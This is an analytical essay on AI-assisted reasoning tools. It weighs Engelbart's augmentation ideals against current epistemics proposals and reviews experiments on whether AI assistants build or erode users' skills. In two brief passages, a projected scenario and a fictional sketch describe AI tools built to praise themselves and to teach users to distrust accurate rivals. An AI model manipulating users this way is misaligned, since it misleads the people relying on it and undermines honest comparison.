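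The new purpose changes who most needs the tool. Engelbart wanted to help any professional with a complex problem, and it did not much matter who came first. Finnveden especially wants to reach the leading AI companies and governments, because they will have the most powerful models first and he cares most about their decisions. He would also like opposition parties and other important groups to get such tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another. A tool that improved the reasoning of a million students but no ministers would succeed by Engelbart's standard, but it might do little for Finnveden's main concern. However, Forethought's plans for public debate depend on ordinary readers, and the Future of Life Foundation also wants individuals to have more power over their lives.

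People also have much less time to learn. Suppose one tool takes a year to build and three years to master, while another takes a year to build and a week to learn. Over fifty years, people could use the first for 46 years and the second for almost 49, so the harder tool would be better if it were over about 7 per cent more useful per year. But if the dangerous period begins in three years, nobody will have mastered the harder tool by then. Engelbart's case for demanding tools therefore depends on having a long future to use them. People who think Licklider's interim is nearly over have a strong reason to prefer tools that are useful from the first day.

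Finnveden is also less committed than Engelbart was to improving the person. He expects that AI systems will eventually do most of the finding out and explaining. He thinks this could spread good information more equally, since copying software costs almost nothing. But once AI systems make the decisions that matter for people's success, people have less reason to form sensible beliefs, and those with sensible beliefs no longer have much advantage over others.

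## Do AI assistants strengthen their users' thinking or replace it?

Neither Engelbart's demonstration nor the figures from Quantum Country showed that a tool had made anyone better at thinking. This effect is easier to study with AI assistants, because a researcher can give one to half of a group and withhold it from the rest. Most of these experiments use tasks with answers that are easy to mark, such as school mathematics and programming. Fewer test the skills Finnveden and Forethought care about most, such as judging a claim or forecasting a war.

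### Three measures

Suppose a newspaper's fact-checker judges 100 claims a week as true or false and gets 70 right. With an AI assistant, she gets 80 right. Her employer usually sees only this second score, which is her performance with the tool.

After a year, a user's AI assistant breaks down. She might now get 76 answers right on her own because she has learned from its explanations, or only 62 because she has stopped looking things up. We can tell whether her own ability has changed only by testing her without the assistant.

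The newspaper could also run the assistant without her. If the assistant gets 85 right alone, the pair does worse than its better member, and the newspaper gets five fewer correct verdicts a week by involving her.

The same assistant could produce all of these results. Engelbart attributed intelligence to the whole system of person, tools and training, so he might have counted the rise from 70 to 80 as augmentation even if she could score only 62 without help. But he also expected the person's own understanding to grow, and a score of 62 would suggest hers had shrunk.

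In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) defines the change in a person as K₁ − K₀, their unassisted capability after a period of use minus their unassisted capability before it. For the fact-checker, this is either +6 or −8. A good test would also check whether the change lasts and carries over to unfamiliar problems. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, which show what people asked for and received but not what they could do the next day without help. Experiments can measure that, though the ones Fan reviews seldom have more than about a thousand participants.

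### What happens when the assistant is removed

In the autumn of 2023, nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey practised mathematics, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others with a tutoring version, and the rest with textbooks and notes (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). The tutoring version drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education*. The experiment ran for four 90-minute sessions and covered about 15 per cent of the semester's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The students then took an exam without AI.

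During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than those with textbooks, and students with the tutor did 127 per cent better. But on the exam, the chatbot group did 17 per cent worse than the textbook group. They had often asked the chatbot for solutions and copied them, and they didn't think they had learned any less.

The tutor avoided nearly all of this harm. Its students did more than twice as well in practice as those with textbooks, but no better on the exam. A school that judged either program by practice scores would have badly overestimated its benefit. The experiment used one school and a model that is now old. A newer model might explain better, but it would also supply finished answers more reliably.

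Liu, Christian and colleagues found a similar drop in adults after only ten to fifteen minutes with an AI assistant. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), they gave people recruited online fraction problems or reading questions. Half had an assistant based on GPT-5 in a sidebar. For the fractions, the assistant was preloaded with each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so they treated pressing "skip" as giving up.

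| Experiment | People analysed | Correct after losing AI | Correct without ever having AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment overestimated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from the assistant. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. When the researchers instead screened people with a test beforehand, the gap between the groups fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping problems could have been due to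 chance.

The smaller gap is still interesting, because people don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. The people with AI had missed some practice, and seeing instant answers may also have made them less willing to make an effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so unaided work feels harder than before. They tested people immediately and paid them the same whatever they scored, so the experiments can't show whether the effect would last until the next day or persist if people had a good reason to try.

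In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people with a stronger interest in the subject. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used, and gave half an assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

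The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz than those without it. The difference is about 15 per cent of the marks, though Shen and Tamkin give it as 17 per cent. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished.

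Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
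| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so the more curious programmers may have asked more questions. People also chose how to use the assistant in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints. But people who ignored the assistant solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the group that never had one. Both of these groups had practised unaided, so some of the gap between them probably comes from differences between the people in them. Such differences could also explain some of the gap between those who asked for hints and those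 who asked for answers, even though all the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start.

### Results in the other direction

AI help can leave people better off. Fan describes a 2026 trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Those who had used an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher when tested without it, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it.

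*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports an earlier trial with 274 participants, in which people learned more from mathematics lessons with hints written by ChatGPT than from lessons with no help. The learners did not have a general assistant that would do the exercises for them. In another trial that Fan reviews, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI system assessed and guided their attempts, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation.

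People tended to do better when they had to attempt the task themselves and the AI system explained or assessed, and worse when it supplied the result. This fits the old finding that practice that feels difficult often produces more lasting learning. The pattern is not yet an established rule, because researchers can randomly assign people an interface but can't control how they think while using it.

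Outside experiments, many people choose to ask AI for the result. Anthropic analysed about 575,000 student conversations and classed nearly half as direct requests for an output with little further engagement, according to Fan's summary. After ChatGPT came out, students on one learning platform spent less time on problems that AI could easily do. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered and rose on unsupervised ones. Other changes in those years could have contributed, but cheating on the unsupervised tests would explain that combination well.

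The research is also uneven in quality. Fan cites a review of 56 studies, only 21 per cent of which had enough participants to meet a minimum standard for detecting an effect. That is a good reason to distrust any single percentage, alarming or not, in this literature.

### What workers say about their own thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) examines AI use at work, where most users are not trying to learn anything and an exam would be an odd way to judge them. The researchers asked 319 people who used AI tools at work at least once a week to describe examples, and analysed 936 of the examples. Participants said they had thought critically in 59 per cent of these, and generally found that thinking took less effort with AI.

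Lee and colleagues found that participants who were more confident that the AI could do a task were less likely to report critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability were more likely to report it. They also found that participants' effort had shifted from producing material to checking it and adapting it to their purpose. For instance, a social care worker considered whether care providers would have the budget and equipment for what the tool suggested.

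A survey can't show that confidence in AI caused people to think less, and the participants judged their own thinking after researchers gave them examples of what to count. The definition was broad, and one teacher gave the example of noticing that a picture for her lesson on hand-washing had no soap dispensers, then changing her request. Less effort may also be sensible. Someone who has found a tool reliable at correcting spelling has little reason to check every correction, and the survey did not test whether people put less effort into the right tasks.

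### Does the pair beat the better of the two?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. In an experiment on identifying birds, people alone got 81 per cent right, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In one on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

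The fact-checker's figures show how a person can make a good system's results worse. The assistant gets 85 of the 100 claims right. She catches 6 of its 15 errors but also overrules 11 of its correct verdicts, so the pair gets 85 + 6 − 11 = 80. To improve on the assistant, she has to correct more verdicts than she spoils. If a later version gets 98 right, she will make the results worse by overruling three or more correct verdicts, even if she catches both errors.

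The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and few of them used generative AI. Models have since become much stronger and now outperform people on many more tasks. In the experiments, people tended to make the results worse on tasks where the AI was better than they were. Newer assistants can also explain their answers and respond to follow-up questions, which might help people see when to overrule them or might make wrong answers more convincing.

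In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Chenglei Si and colleagues found that people who checked claims by reading a model's explanations were about as accurate as people who used a search engine, and much faster. But they relied too much on the explanations that were wrong. When the model gave arguments on both sides, they relied on it less but were still no more accurate than people with a search engine. A tool for judging claims could therefore save its users a lot of time without making their beliefs more accurate.

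Forecasting looks more promising. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people six forecasting questions. Those who could consult an assistant based on a strong model were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than those with a weaker model that gave no forecasts. The improvement appeared even when the researchers told the strong model to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. So people may have benefited more from its information, or from having to discuss the question, than from being taught to forecast well. One unusual question strongly affected the results, and the experiment did not test whether people forecast better afterwards without help.

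### The researchers who claim Engelbart

Researchers in human-computer interaction, the academic study of how people use computers, now make the strongest institutional claim to Engelbart's legacy. Lev Tankelevitch, Elena Glassman and colleagues proposed a workshop called *Tools for Thought* (2025) for CHI, the field's main conference. They wrote that generative AI could help build the kind of tools Engelbart and Kay had envisioned. They aimed to augment human thought as well as protect it from automation.

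The organizers planned for 30 participants at the first workshop, in Yokohama, but nearly twice as many came. A second workshop followed in Barcelona in April 2026. Microsoft Research, which has its own Tools for Thought project, describes the first workshop as an attempt to map the field and the second as a move towards principles and working tools. Tankelevitch and Advait Sarkar belong to the Microsoft team and also worked on the survey of critical thinking. Microsoft sells AI assistants, so it has an interest in finding that better design can solve the problem, but the team has published evidence unfavorable to such products.

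These researchers are more cautious than Engelbart was when they discuss thinking. In their account of the first workshop, Tankelevitch and colleagues write that AI's polished, agreeable answers may remove the doubt that normally makes people investigate. They also ask when "lazy" use is a sensible reallocation of effort. A designer who has a model produce twenty rough alternatives may have more energy left for choosing between them. But if the model supplies ideas too early, she may settle on one before she understands the problem.

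The outcome also depends on the user's skill. In one study presented at the workshop, students used AI to find errors in machine learning code. Those who already understood the problem asked specific, planned questions and did better. The others asked vague questions and followed the AI's unproductive suggestions. The people who most need help may therefore be least able to use it well, although, according to the account, long experience can also keep experts from seeing new approaches.

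### Assistants that make people think

The workshop researchers want some assistants to question or challenge their users, and describe these systems as provocateurs, antagonists or coaches. Suppose a user reads that a city's cameras must have prevented crime because crime fell after they were installed. An ordinary assistant would say that the conclusion does not follow, because crime might have fallen for other reasons. A questioning assistant would ask, "If crime fell after the cameras went up, does it follow that the cameras caused the drop?" Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged the logic of statements better when the AI phrased its explanations as questions.

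Other designs delay the answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos made some people wait for an AI recommendation or commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. These people accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who just got an explanation with each recommendation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also worked better for people who enjoy hard thinking, though these people may have needed them least.

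A prompt to reflect can fail because people don't know what to do with it. A beginner who reads "How could your argument be stronger?" may have no idea. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which each of 329 students received specific suggestions about their work, questions that encouraged reflection, or both. The odds that students revised their work were about three times as high with specific suggestions as with reflective questions alone, and highest with both. Revision isn't the same as learning, but a student who ignores feedback will probably learn little from it.

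Withholding answers is the best-tested remedy, because the Turkish school tried it with so many students. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) also reports encouraging results for disadvantaged students from an AI mentor that asked about strategy and could not give answers. The mentoring programme combined several restrictions, so it is hard to know which helped.

These designs work only while people use them. The Turkish students had the tutor because the researchers assigned it to them, but at home a student who wants the answer can open an ordinary chatbot instead. Even in Shen and Tamkin's early trials, about a third of the group banned from using AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Liu and colleagues therefore call tutoring modes and limits on use "band-aids" and want AI developers to train systems to support people's long-term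 abilities. That would help only if customers accepted such systems, and Buçinca's results suggest that many would rather not.

A designer could limit the friction to decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences. A minister's adviser might write down her own estimate before seeing the machine's once a week, but she would stop if the software required it for every email. The experiments on friction mostly measure single sessions, so they don't show how long even a motivated person would tolerate it.

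### Can people check a machine that is better than they are?

When the model is more accurate alone, a person can still choose the question, supply facts it lacks and decide what risks are acceptable. The social care worker knew what a real care provider could afford. She can contribute this without being better than the model at anything it does, as long as she understands its answer well enough to see where her own knowledge applies.

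Checking the answer itself is easier for some tasks than others. One worker in the survey had an assistant write code for a web application, then ran it and watched what it did. Someone who can't program could do the same and notice a button that doesn't work, but would probably miss a fault that exposes customers' passwords. Even an expert can't test a forecast about a war in five years this way. She has to examine the reasoning, which takes much of the skill needed to make the forecast.

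People usually learn to find and diagnose errors by doing the work themselves. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who worked without AI scored higher on a quiz than those who used it, and the gap was largest on debugging. The typical programmer without AI had run into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. The unassisted group probably learned to recognise errors by working through them. In the 1980s, Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem as an irony of automation. Machines take over the routine cases and leave people the exceptions, but people then lose the routine practice that would have prepared them for those exceptions.

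The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes experts who lose a skill from beginners who never acquire it. There is some evidence for both. A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland found that after clinics introduced AI, the share of examinations done without it in which doctors found a type of precancerous growth fell from about 28 to 22 per cent. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, it developed within months in doctors with long experience.

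### Is dependence harmful if the tool is reliable?

Many people think this worry repeats an old mistake. Teachers of arithmetic objected to calculators, and Socrates objected to writing. Nobody tests accountants without their spreadsheets, so perhaps nobody should test other people without their AI. Tankelevitch, Glassman and colleagues mention a philosophical version of this view, the extended mind thesis, which holds that some external tools are effectively part of a person's mind. In the best-known example, a man with memory loss writes addresses in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories. On this view, testing him without the notebook would be like testing someone else after removing part of their brain.

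This is a good argument about the notebook, but the man chose what to write in it and believed those things when he wrote them. An assistant's answers come from a system someone else trained, and he may never have considered them before. If a company changes the model, the contents of his "mind" change without his knowledge.

Liu and colleagues instead reply that a skill that looks easy to delegate may be a necessary step towards one that people still need. A calculator can add fractions, for example, but children who never learn to do so will find algebra much harder. This argument is most persuasive for children and beginners, and much less so for a retired engineer who lets an assistant plan his holiday.

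Reliability is also harder to establish for an assistant than for a calculator. A calculator that multiplies correctly today will do so tomorrow, and anyone can check a few results on paper. An assistant may be excellent on tax law and poor on local planning rules but answer equally fluently on both, so somebody has to find out where it fails. If independent experts do this well, most people can rely on their findings, as they already rely on others to test medicines. But if those experts lose the skill, everyone else's trust becomes less safe.

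So dependence seems fairly harmless when mistakes soon become obvious, the skill isn't a step towards another one, and enough other people keep it. When people judge political claims and long-range forecasts, their mistakes usually take longer to show. Too few people may keep the skill of judging them if officials, journalists and researchers all use the same few assistants. Forethought warns about this kind of dependence in its own proposals. It would do the most damage if an AI system turned out to be untrustworthy, since people would then need to notice without its help.

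## Which lessons do the current proposals take up, and which do they leave out?

Engelbart's laboratory learned from its clients that few outsiders wanted to work the way its staff did. Forethought doubts from the start that many people would look for its tools for collective epistemics, though the tools would do the most good if they reached a great many people. Most of what it says about users concerns ways around this problem.

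### How the tools might reach people

Forethought allows that somebody might make a product with mass appeal, such as an "epistemic guardian angel" that protects people from manipulation and sells to roughly the people who buy antivirus software. The comparison is a little optimistic, because people buy antivirus software knowing that a virus could destroy their files, while someone misled by an article usually doesn't know it.

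Forethought's other suggestions don't require the public to choose anything. One is to build the tools into websites and browsers that people already use, as X did with Community Notes. "Community notes for everything" would extend these notes across the web. AI systems would write them, and classifiers would predict whether a wide range of readers would find them helpful, so notes could appear before many people had rated them. Forethought guesses that covering a tweet would take about 1,000 tokens and cost between one and ten cents. For a tweet with 10,000 readers, that is at most a thousandth of a cent per reader. Forethought therefore expects the harder questions to be whether people will adopt the technology and whether they will trust the good versions rather than the distorted ones.

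Experts could also use the tools on everyone else's behalf. Most people never look at weather satellite data, but they get better forecasts because forecasters do. Similarly, Forethought would publish tests of how honest and unbiased AI systems are. In a "flip test", for example, evaluators change only which company or ideology a position belongs to and see whether the system's judgement changes. Forethought expects most people never to look up the results, so it would write them for journalists and others who do. It would also let other companies' software use its tools in the background.

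Finally, a builder could start with "hair-on-fire" users, a small group whose need is so pressing that they will put up with an imperfect tool. Reliability tracking would score public figures on whether they get facts right, make accurate predictions and keep their promises. Forethought suggests selling these scores to finance companies. A fund that buys shares because a chief executive has promised a new factory by June may lose money if the factory opens in December, so the fund might well pay to find out how often that executive keeps promises. Forethought also suggests rating technology pundits for people who spend a lot of time online. These people seem less suitable as first users, because those who follow pundits for the argument lose nothing when a prediction fails.

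Goldhaber and Sourbut also worry about demand, and think "distribution and uptake" is plausibly the biggest challenge for their epistemic stack. They do not expect many people to use the shared record of claims directly. Readers would benefit from it through news sites, encyclopedias and chatbots, and their AI assistants would check claims more diligently than they would themselves. The chapter list for the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How AI Can Help Humanity Reason Better (with Oly Sourbut)* includes "Human use and atrophy" and "Demand, trust and Wikipedia".

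If assistants do the checking, the few companies that make them decide whether it is adopted. Persuading those companies is much easier than persuading millions of people to install something, but the public's access to the record would then depend on whether the companies found it worth paying for.

### Provenance tracing and the need for scale

Forethought's version of the epistemic stack is called provenance tracing. A reader could click on a claim, follow it back through each citation to the original data, and see a reliability score for every link. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, though errors could accumulate when models work on the output of other models. Its main concern is that the system seems to make most sense at a large scale, so builders would learn little from a small version about which design choices were good.

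In a made-up example, a newspaper's claim about heat pumps goes back through four documents: the article, a press release, a scientific paper and a set of measurements. If the record covers a random 10 per cent of such documents, it will contain the whole chain for only one claim in 10,000. At 50 per cent coverage it will contain one chain in 16, and at 90 per cent about two in three. If coverage were 10 per cent in the first year, someone who tried the system ten times that year would almost certainly find a gap every time and have no reason to come back. The real odds would be better, because many articles depend on the same well-known sources, which the builders could process first.

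Forethought proposes starting with parts that are useful by themselves. A "cite-checker", for example, would be a button that compares a sentence with the passage it cites and shows the two side by side. It needs only two documents, and it would help a peer reviewer from the first day even if nobody else had it. Another possibility is to cover one field thoroughly, since a medical specialty with 5,000 relevant papers could reach 90 per cent coverage long before the whole web did.

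This is sensible advice, but a popular cite-checker would show only that people want to check citations. It would be little evidence of whether they would contribute to a public record or consult one. Forethought suggests that if no useful part can be found, people could still do serious engineering before there is demand. Earlier experience supports this option least, since Arbital's team designed several versions of its site for contributors who mostly never came.

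### Trust lock-in

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that adoption will matter more as AI takes over software development. Around 2024, the models were not good enough for many of these tools. By April 2026, Forethought believed that many could work with existing models but that people had not built them. Later, anyone willing to pay for enough computing power might build a strong version quickly. Builders would then have more trouble getting people to trust the right tools and making sure the tools are accurate on questions whose answers are hard to check.

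Trust and adoption reinforce each other, since people adopt tools they trust and tend to trust tools that many others use. This can lead to what Forethought calls "trust lock-in", where people rely on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust and better tools can't displace it. Someone with an agenda might present a manipulative tool as neutral. Forethought thinks it may be more likely that a mediocre product arrives first, and that its owner then has a commercial reason to make it praise itself and criticize its rivals.

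*A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in* turns this into fiction. Evaluations show that a system called DR-BAYSIAN is the most accurate, but hardly anyone cares. It is unpleasant to chat with and gets little promotion, while consultancies sell managers punchier, more confident systems with fancy graphics. A partisan rival has become especially good at teaching its users to distrust DR-BAYSIAN. A story can't show how likely this is, but it identifies a weak point in plans to publish evaluations, which is that people may know, or could easily find out, which tool is best and still prefer another.

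Users would also be slow to discover a better tool through ordinary experience. Suppose a woman reads 20 claims a day with a tool that judges 80 per cent of them correctly, and a rival tool judges those and half of the rest correctly, for a total of 90 per cent. If she checks one claim in a hundred herself, she makes one check every five days, and she checks a claim on which the two tools differ about once every 50 days. Even then, she would notice the difference only if she were running both tools. So somebody has to compare such tools systematically, and users have to pay attention to the results.

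Forethought wants open systems with records that outsiders can inspect, so that evidence can settle disputes about a tool. It suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money could evaluate other people's tools, which would be cheaper than building their own. It also wants early versions put into use where lack of adoption is the main obstacle, even if they are not yet very good. Forethought acknowledges that this might encourage lock-in, but replies that some tool will come first anyway, and that it would be worse if the people who worry about lock-in were the ones who held back.

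That reply works well if several companies are about to release similar products, but less well if nobody else would have built the tool for years. In that case, the early version creates the established position that later tools have to overcome. Methods for winning users can also worsen lock-in. A tool that comes with the browser gains millions of users who never chose it, and people who didn't compare tools before adopting one may not do so afterwards.

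Even if inspection produced good evidence, people might still not trust the tools. In the comments on Forethought's newsletter, a reader asked whether people would trust the models not to be subtly biased. The person who replied agreed that this trust is important and expected to find out partly as the work went on, correcting the models or prompts where necessary. The reader still worried that half of the public would think a perfectly fair tool leaned left and the other half that it leaned right, and suggested building a separate language model for these projects and disclosing all of its training data. Full disclosure would help the few specialists who can examine training data, but everyone else would still have to decide whether to trust those specialists.

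### The lessons compared

The earlier tools suggest at least seven lessons for anyone who wants people to use a new tool. The verdicts below concern the text of the proposals.

| Lesson | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a pressing need | Taken up | Forethought tells builders to choose hair-on-fire users and make prototypes for them |
| Let those who do the work gain from it | Partly taken up | Forethought offers writers help with their own drafts; Goldhaber and Sourbut want power users' research to benefit others but don't say what would keep them contributing |
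| Keep learning cost low | Taken up | Notes and highlights appear as people read, with one-line explanations |
| Develop practice and training with the tool | Partly taken up | Forethought mentions classroom tools that teach people to recognise rhetorical tricks; a less prominent essay, discussed below, makes training central |
| Build inside a serious context of use | Partly taken up | Forethought names peer review, legislative work and finance, mostly as markets for a product |
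| Observe long use | Absent | Forethought asks for market research, feedback and tests of accuracy, but has no plan to follow users for months |
| Attend to emotion and motive | Partly taken up | Forethought would make reliability "a point of pride" for pundits, but says little about what would keep readers interested |

The agendas are strongest on how people start using a tool. They cover who needs it and how to make it easy to start, but they cover much less of what happens after six months, when the novelty has gone and habits have formed. Engelbart thought a tool's real value would appear then. The experiments on AI assistants suggest that users may also lose skills at this stage, a danger Forethought itself names.

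The lesson about a serious context of use is harder to apply than it looks. For reliability tracking, one option Forethought suggests is a product used inside a single organisation, where staff would record predictions and managers would learn whose were reliable. A research group could build this for itself and quickly find out whether it improved decisions. But Engelbart's laboratory also built tools for its own use, and what its staff tolerated turned out to be a poor guide to what other people would. It might be better for the builders to work in somebody else's workplace, for instance alongside legislative committee clerks who must check 300 public comments by a deadline.

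A lesson left out of an essay may still be applied in practice. According to the same Forethought comment thread, several projects from the Future of Life Foundation's 2025 fellowship are continuing, some with the foundation's support. Their builders may be watching users closely without having written about it. The fellowship lasted twelve weeks, which was long enough to show whether people understood a prototype but too short to show whether they would still use it a year later.

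Forethought suggests automating a kind of research by recording the internal discussions of the people who do it and having AI systems learn from them. Recordings made before and after a team adopted a new tool could also provide the evidence needed to tell whether its members began to ask different questions. Forethought doesn't propose this, but it would add little to the cost.

### Tools that reward practice

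*Thick practices for AI tools*, an essay from November 2025, departs from the preference for easy tools. It contrasts the calculator with the guitar. People can use a calculator immediately and master it within days, whereas a beginner needs weeks to learn to play a song on the guitar and can put years of effort into the instrument. The essay calls the skills and culture around a guitar a "thick" practice. Players learn to make good music and to recognise it, and they pass on both skills through teachers, jargon and shared standards.

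The essay finds thick practices in forecasting and in open-source intelligence, where groups such as Bellingcat use public photographs and records to investigate war crimes. Both have training exercises, guides for newcomers and recognised experts. The essay classes search engines, Community Notes and forecasting bots as thin. A forecasting bot may supply an excellent probability, but an organisation still needs a way to use that probability in its decisions.

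The essay suggests that designers could learn from the abacus. A trained user can do sums by moving imaginary beads, while nobody can calculate by imagining a calculator's buttons. This is a practical test of whether a tool has taught its users a skill they can use without it. Rhetoric highlighting would pass if, after some months, a reader began to notice selective quotations in printed books.

The essay also says that designers should build a community and a curriculum along with the software. This is close to Engelbart's view that tools and training have to develop together, and it faces the same difficulty. Forecasting and open-source intelligence became thick practices with the help of people who already enjoyed them. A ministry that needs better judgement next month can hire a few of those people, but it can't get most of its staff to take up either practice as a hobby.

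### An hour with rhetoric highlighting

Forethought's figures of 600 sentences an hour and 3 million tokens cover the computer's work but not the reader's. We can estimate the reader's work with invented figures. In this example, 30 of the 600 sentences mislead. The detector flags 90 per cent of them (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 90 per cent of the others (its specificity). The reader takes 20 seconds to read and judge each flag.

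The detector will catch 27 of the 30 misleading sentences, but it will also flag 57 of the 570 sound ones. Only about a third of its 84 flags will be right. Checking them all takes 28 minutes, so an hour's reading becomes almost an hour and a half. The result depends heavily on how often the detector flags sound sentences and on how many sentences are misleading.

| Misleading sentences in 600 | Specificity | Flags an hour | Correct flags | Time to check them |
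|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | 84 | 27 | 28 minutes |
| 30 | 99% | 33 | 27 | 11 minutes |
| 3 | 90% | 62 | 3 | 21 minutes |
| 3 | 99% | 9 | 3 | 3 minutes |

The two rows with only three misleading sentences show what happens if Forethought succeeds and writers mostly stop trying to mislead. About 19 in 20 of the weaker detector's flags are then wrong. Readers would reasonably turn it off, and writers would have less to fear from it. A tool that works by deterrence therefore has to become more accurate as people become more honest.

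Forethought plans to show only the most useful flags. If the software showed the ten it rated most likely to be correct, and nine were right, the reader would spend a little over three minutes on them. But 21 misleading sentences would be unmarked, and she might take the lack of a mark as approval. A reader who never checks the flags saves even more time but ends up distrusting whatever the software has underlined.

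Sharing one analysis among all of an article's readers keeps the computing cost down. Under Forethought's assumptions, analyzing a 40-sentence article uses 200,000 tokens, which cost about seven cents at Forethought's lowest price. But sharing the analysis doesn't reduce the time each reader spends on flags. With the first detector in the table, each reader would see five or six flags and spend nearly two minutes on them. Ten thousand readers would spend more than 300 hours in total, about two thirds of it on false alarms.

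The version for writers looks much better on these figures. A journalist could spend the same two minutes on her draft before publication, and her 10,000 readers would get a clearer article without seeing any flags. This is Grudin's imbalance again, since she does the work and her readers benefit, but the two minutes are worth it to her if they save her from a correction or an angry email. Forethought lists writers among its possible hair-on-fire users, and a scientist about to face hostile reviewers probably fits that description better than a newspaper reader does.

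A writer who wants to mislead has no reason to install the tool, except to rephrase a misleading sentence until the tool stops flagging it. The version for writers would therefore mainly reduce honest mistakes. To deter deliberate deception, someone else, such as an editor, a rival newspaper or a reader's assistant, has to run the software on the finished article.

### Do language models remove the old costs?

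Advocates can reply that the earlier tools failed because people had to do tedious work that models can now do for them. People no longer have to memorise chords or sort remarks into issues and positions. Goldhaber and Sourbut expect models to supply cheap clerical labour and people to contribute occasional judgement. A reader who finds even a one-line explanation confusing can ask a chatbot what it means.

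This addresses the complaint about structure quite well. In the epistemic stack, it could also improve the balance between work and benefit, because a power user would have no extra work if the software automatically saved her investigation for others to reuse. Shared calendars may have caught on for a similar reason.

However, the plan conflicts with the search for hair-on-fire users, because the people who most need good information often have the most reason to keep it private. A fund that discovers a chief executive breaks his promises will want to trade on this before anyone else knows. A reporter won't publish her list of sources before her story, and a government analyst may not be allowed to publish at all. Academics and hobbyists would contribute more readily, but fewer of them need the information urgently.

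With models, users also still have to learn to recognize errors, and this may be harder than before. Users of NLS had to learn how to operate it, but they could see at once when they had pressed the wrong keys. People can operate an AI fact-checker immediately, but it gives them little help in recognizing its mistakes, because a false explanation can read as smoothly as a true one. An easy interface may therefore bring in many users before any of them know how far to trust the tool.

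### Is there time to learn from users?

If dangerous AI systems are a few years away, there may seem to be too little time for a long study of users. *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* argues that better collective reasoning and coordination might reduce the danger even more than technical alignment work. A commenter on the post observed that the plan works only if useful tools become cheap and widely available before it is too late. The author agreed, but thought that society was getting far less from existing models than it could. Tools that everyone needs might require nothing better than Claude 4, a model from 2025. Tools that need more powerful models, such as those for international negotiations or for overseeing AI laboratories, would need only a few users.

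Models have improved a great deal since then, which strengthens the first half of this argument. The second half depends on a small group of users being easy to win over. A negotiation between two governments may involve only a few hundred people, but each side has reason to distrust any software the other recommends, and some of those people benefit from the present confusion. The post itself lists international coordination and democratic oversight as the cases where adoption could be very difficult.

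A shortage of time is a good argument against tools that take years to master. A commenter on *Thick practices for AI tools* added that people hesitate to develop skill with a particular model when the next release might make that skill useless. The author replied that some skills survive such changes. Programmers learn new languages every few years, and a security expert's habit of looking for weaknesses carries over to each new technology. But they conceded that techniques tied to one generation of image models might well become obsolete.

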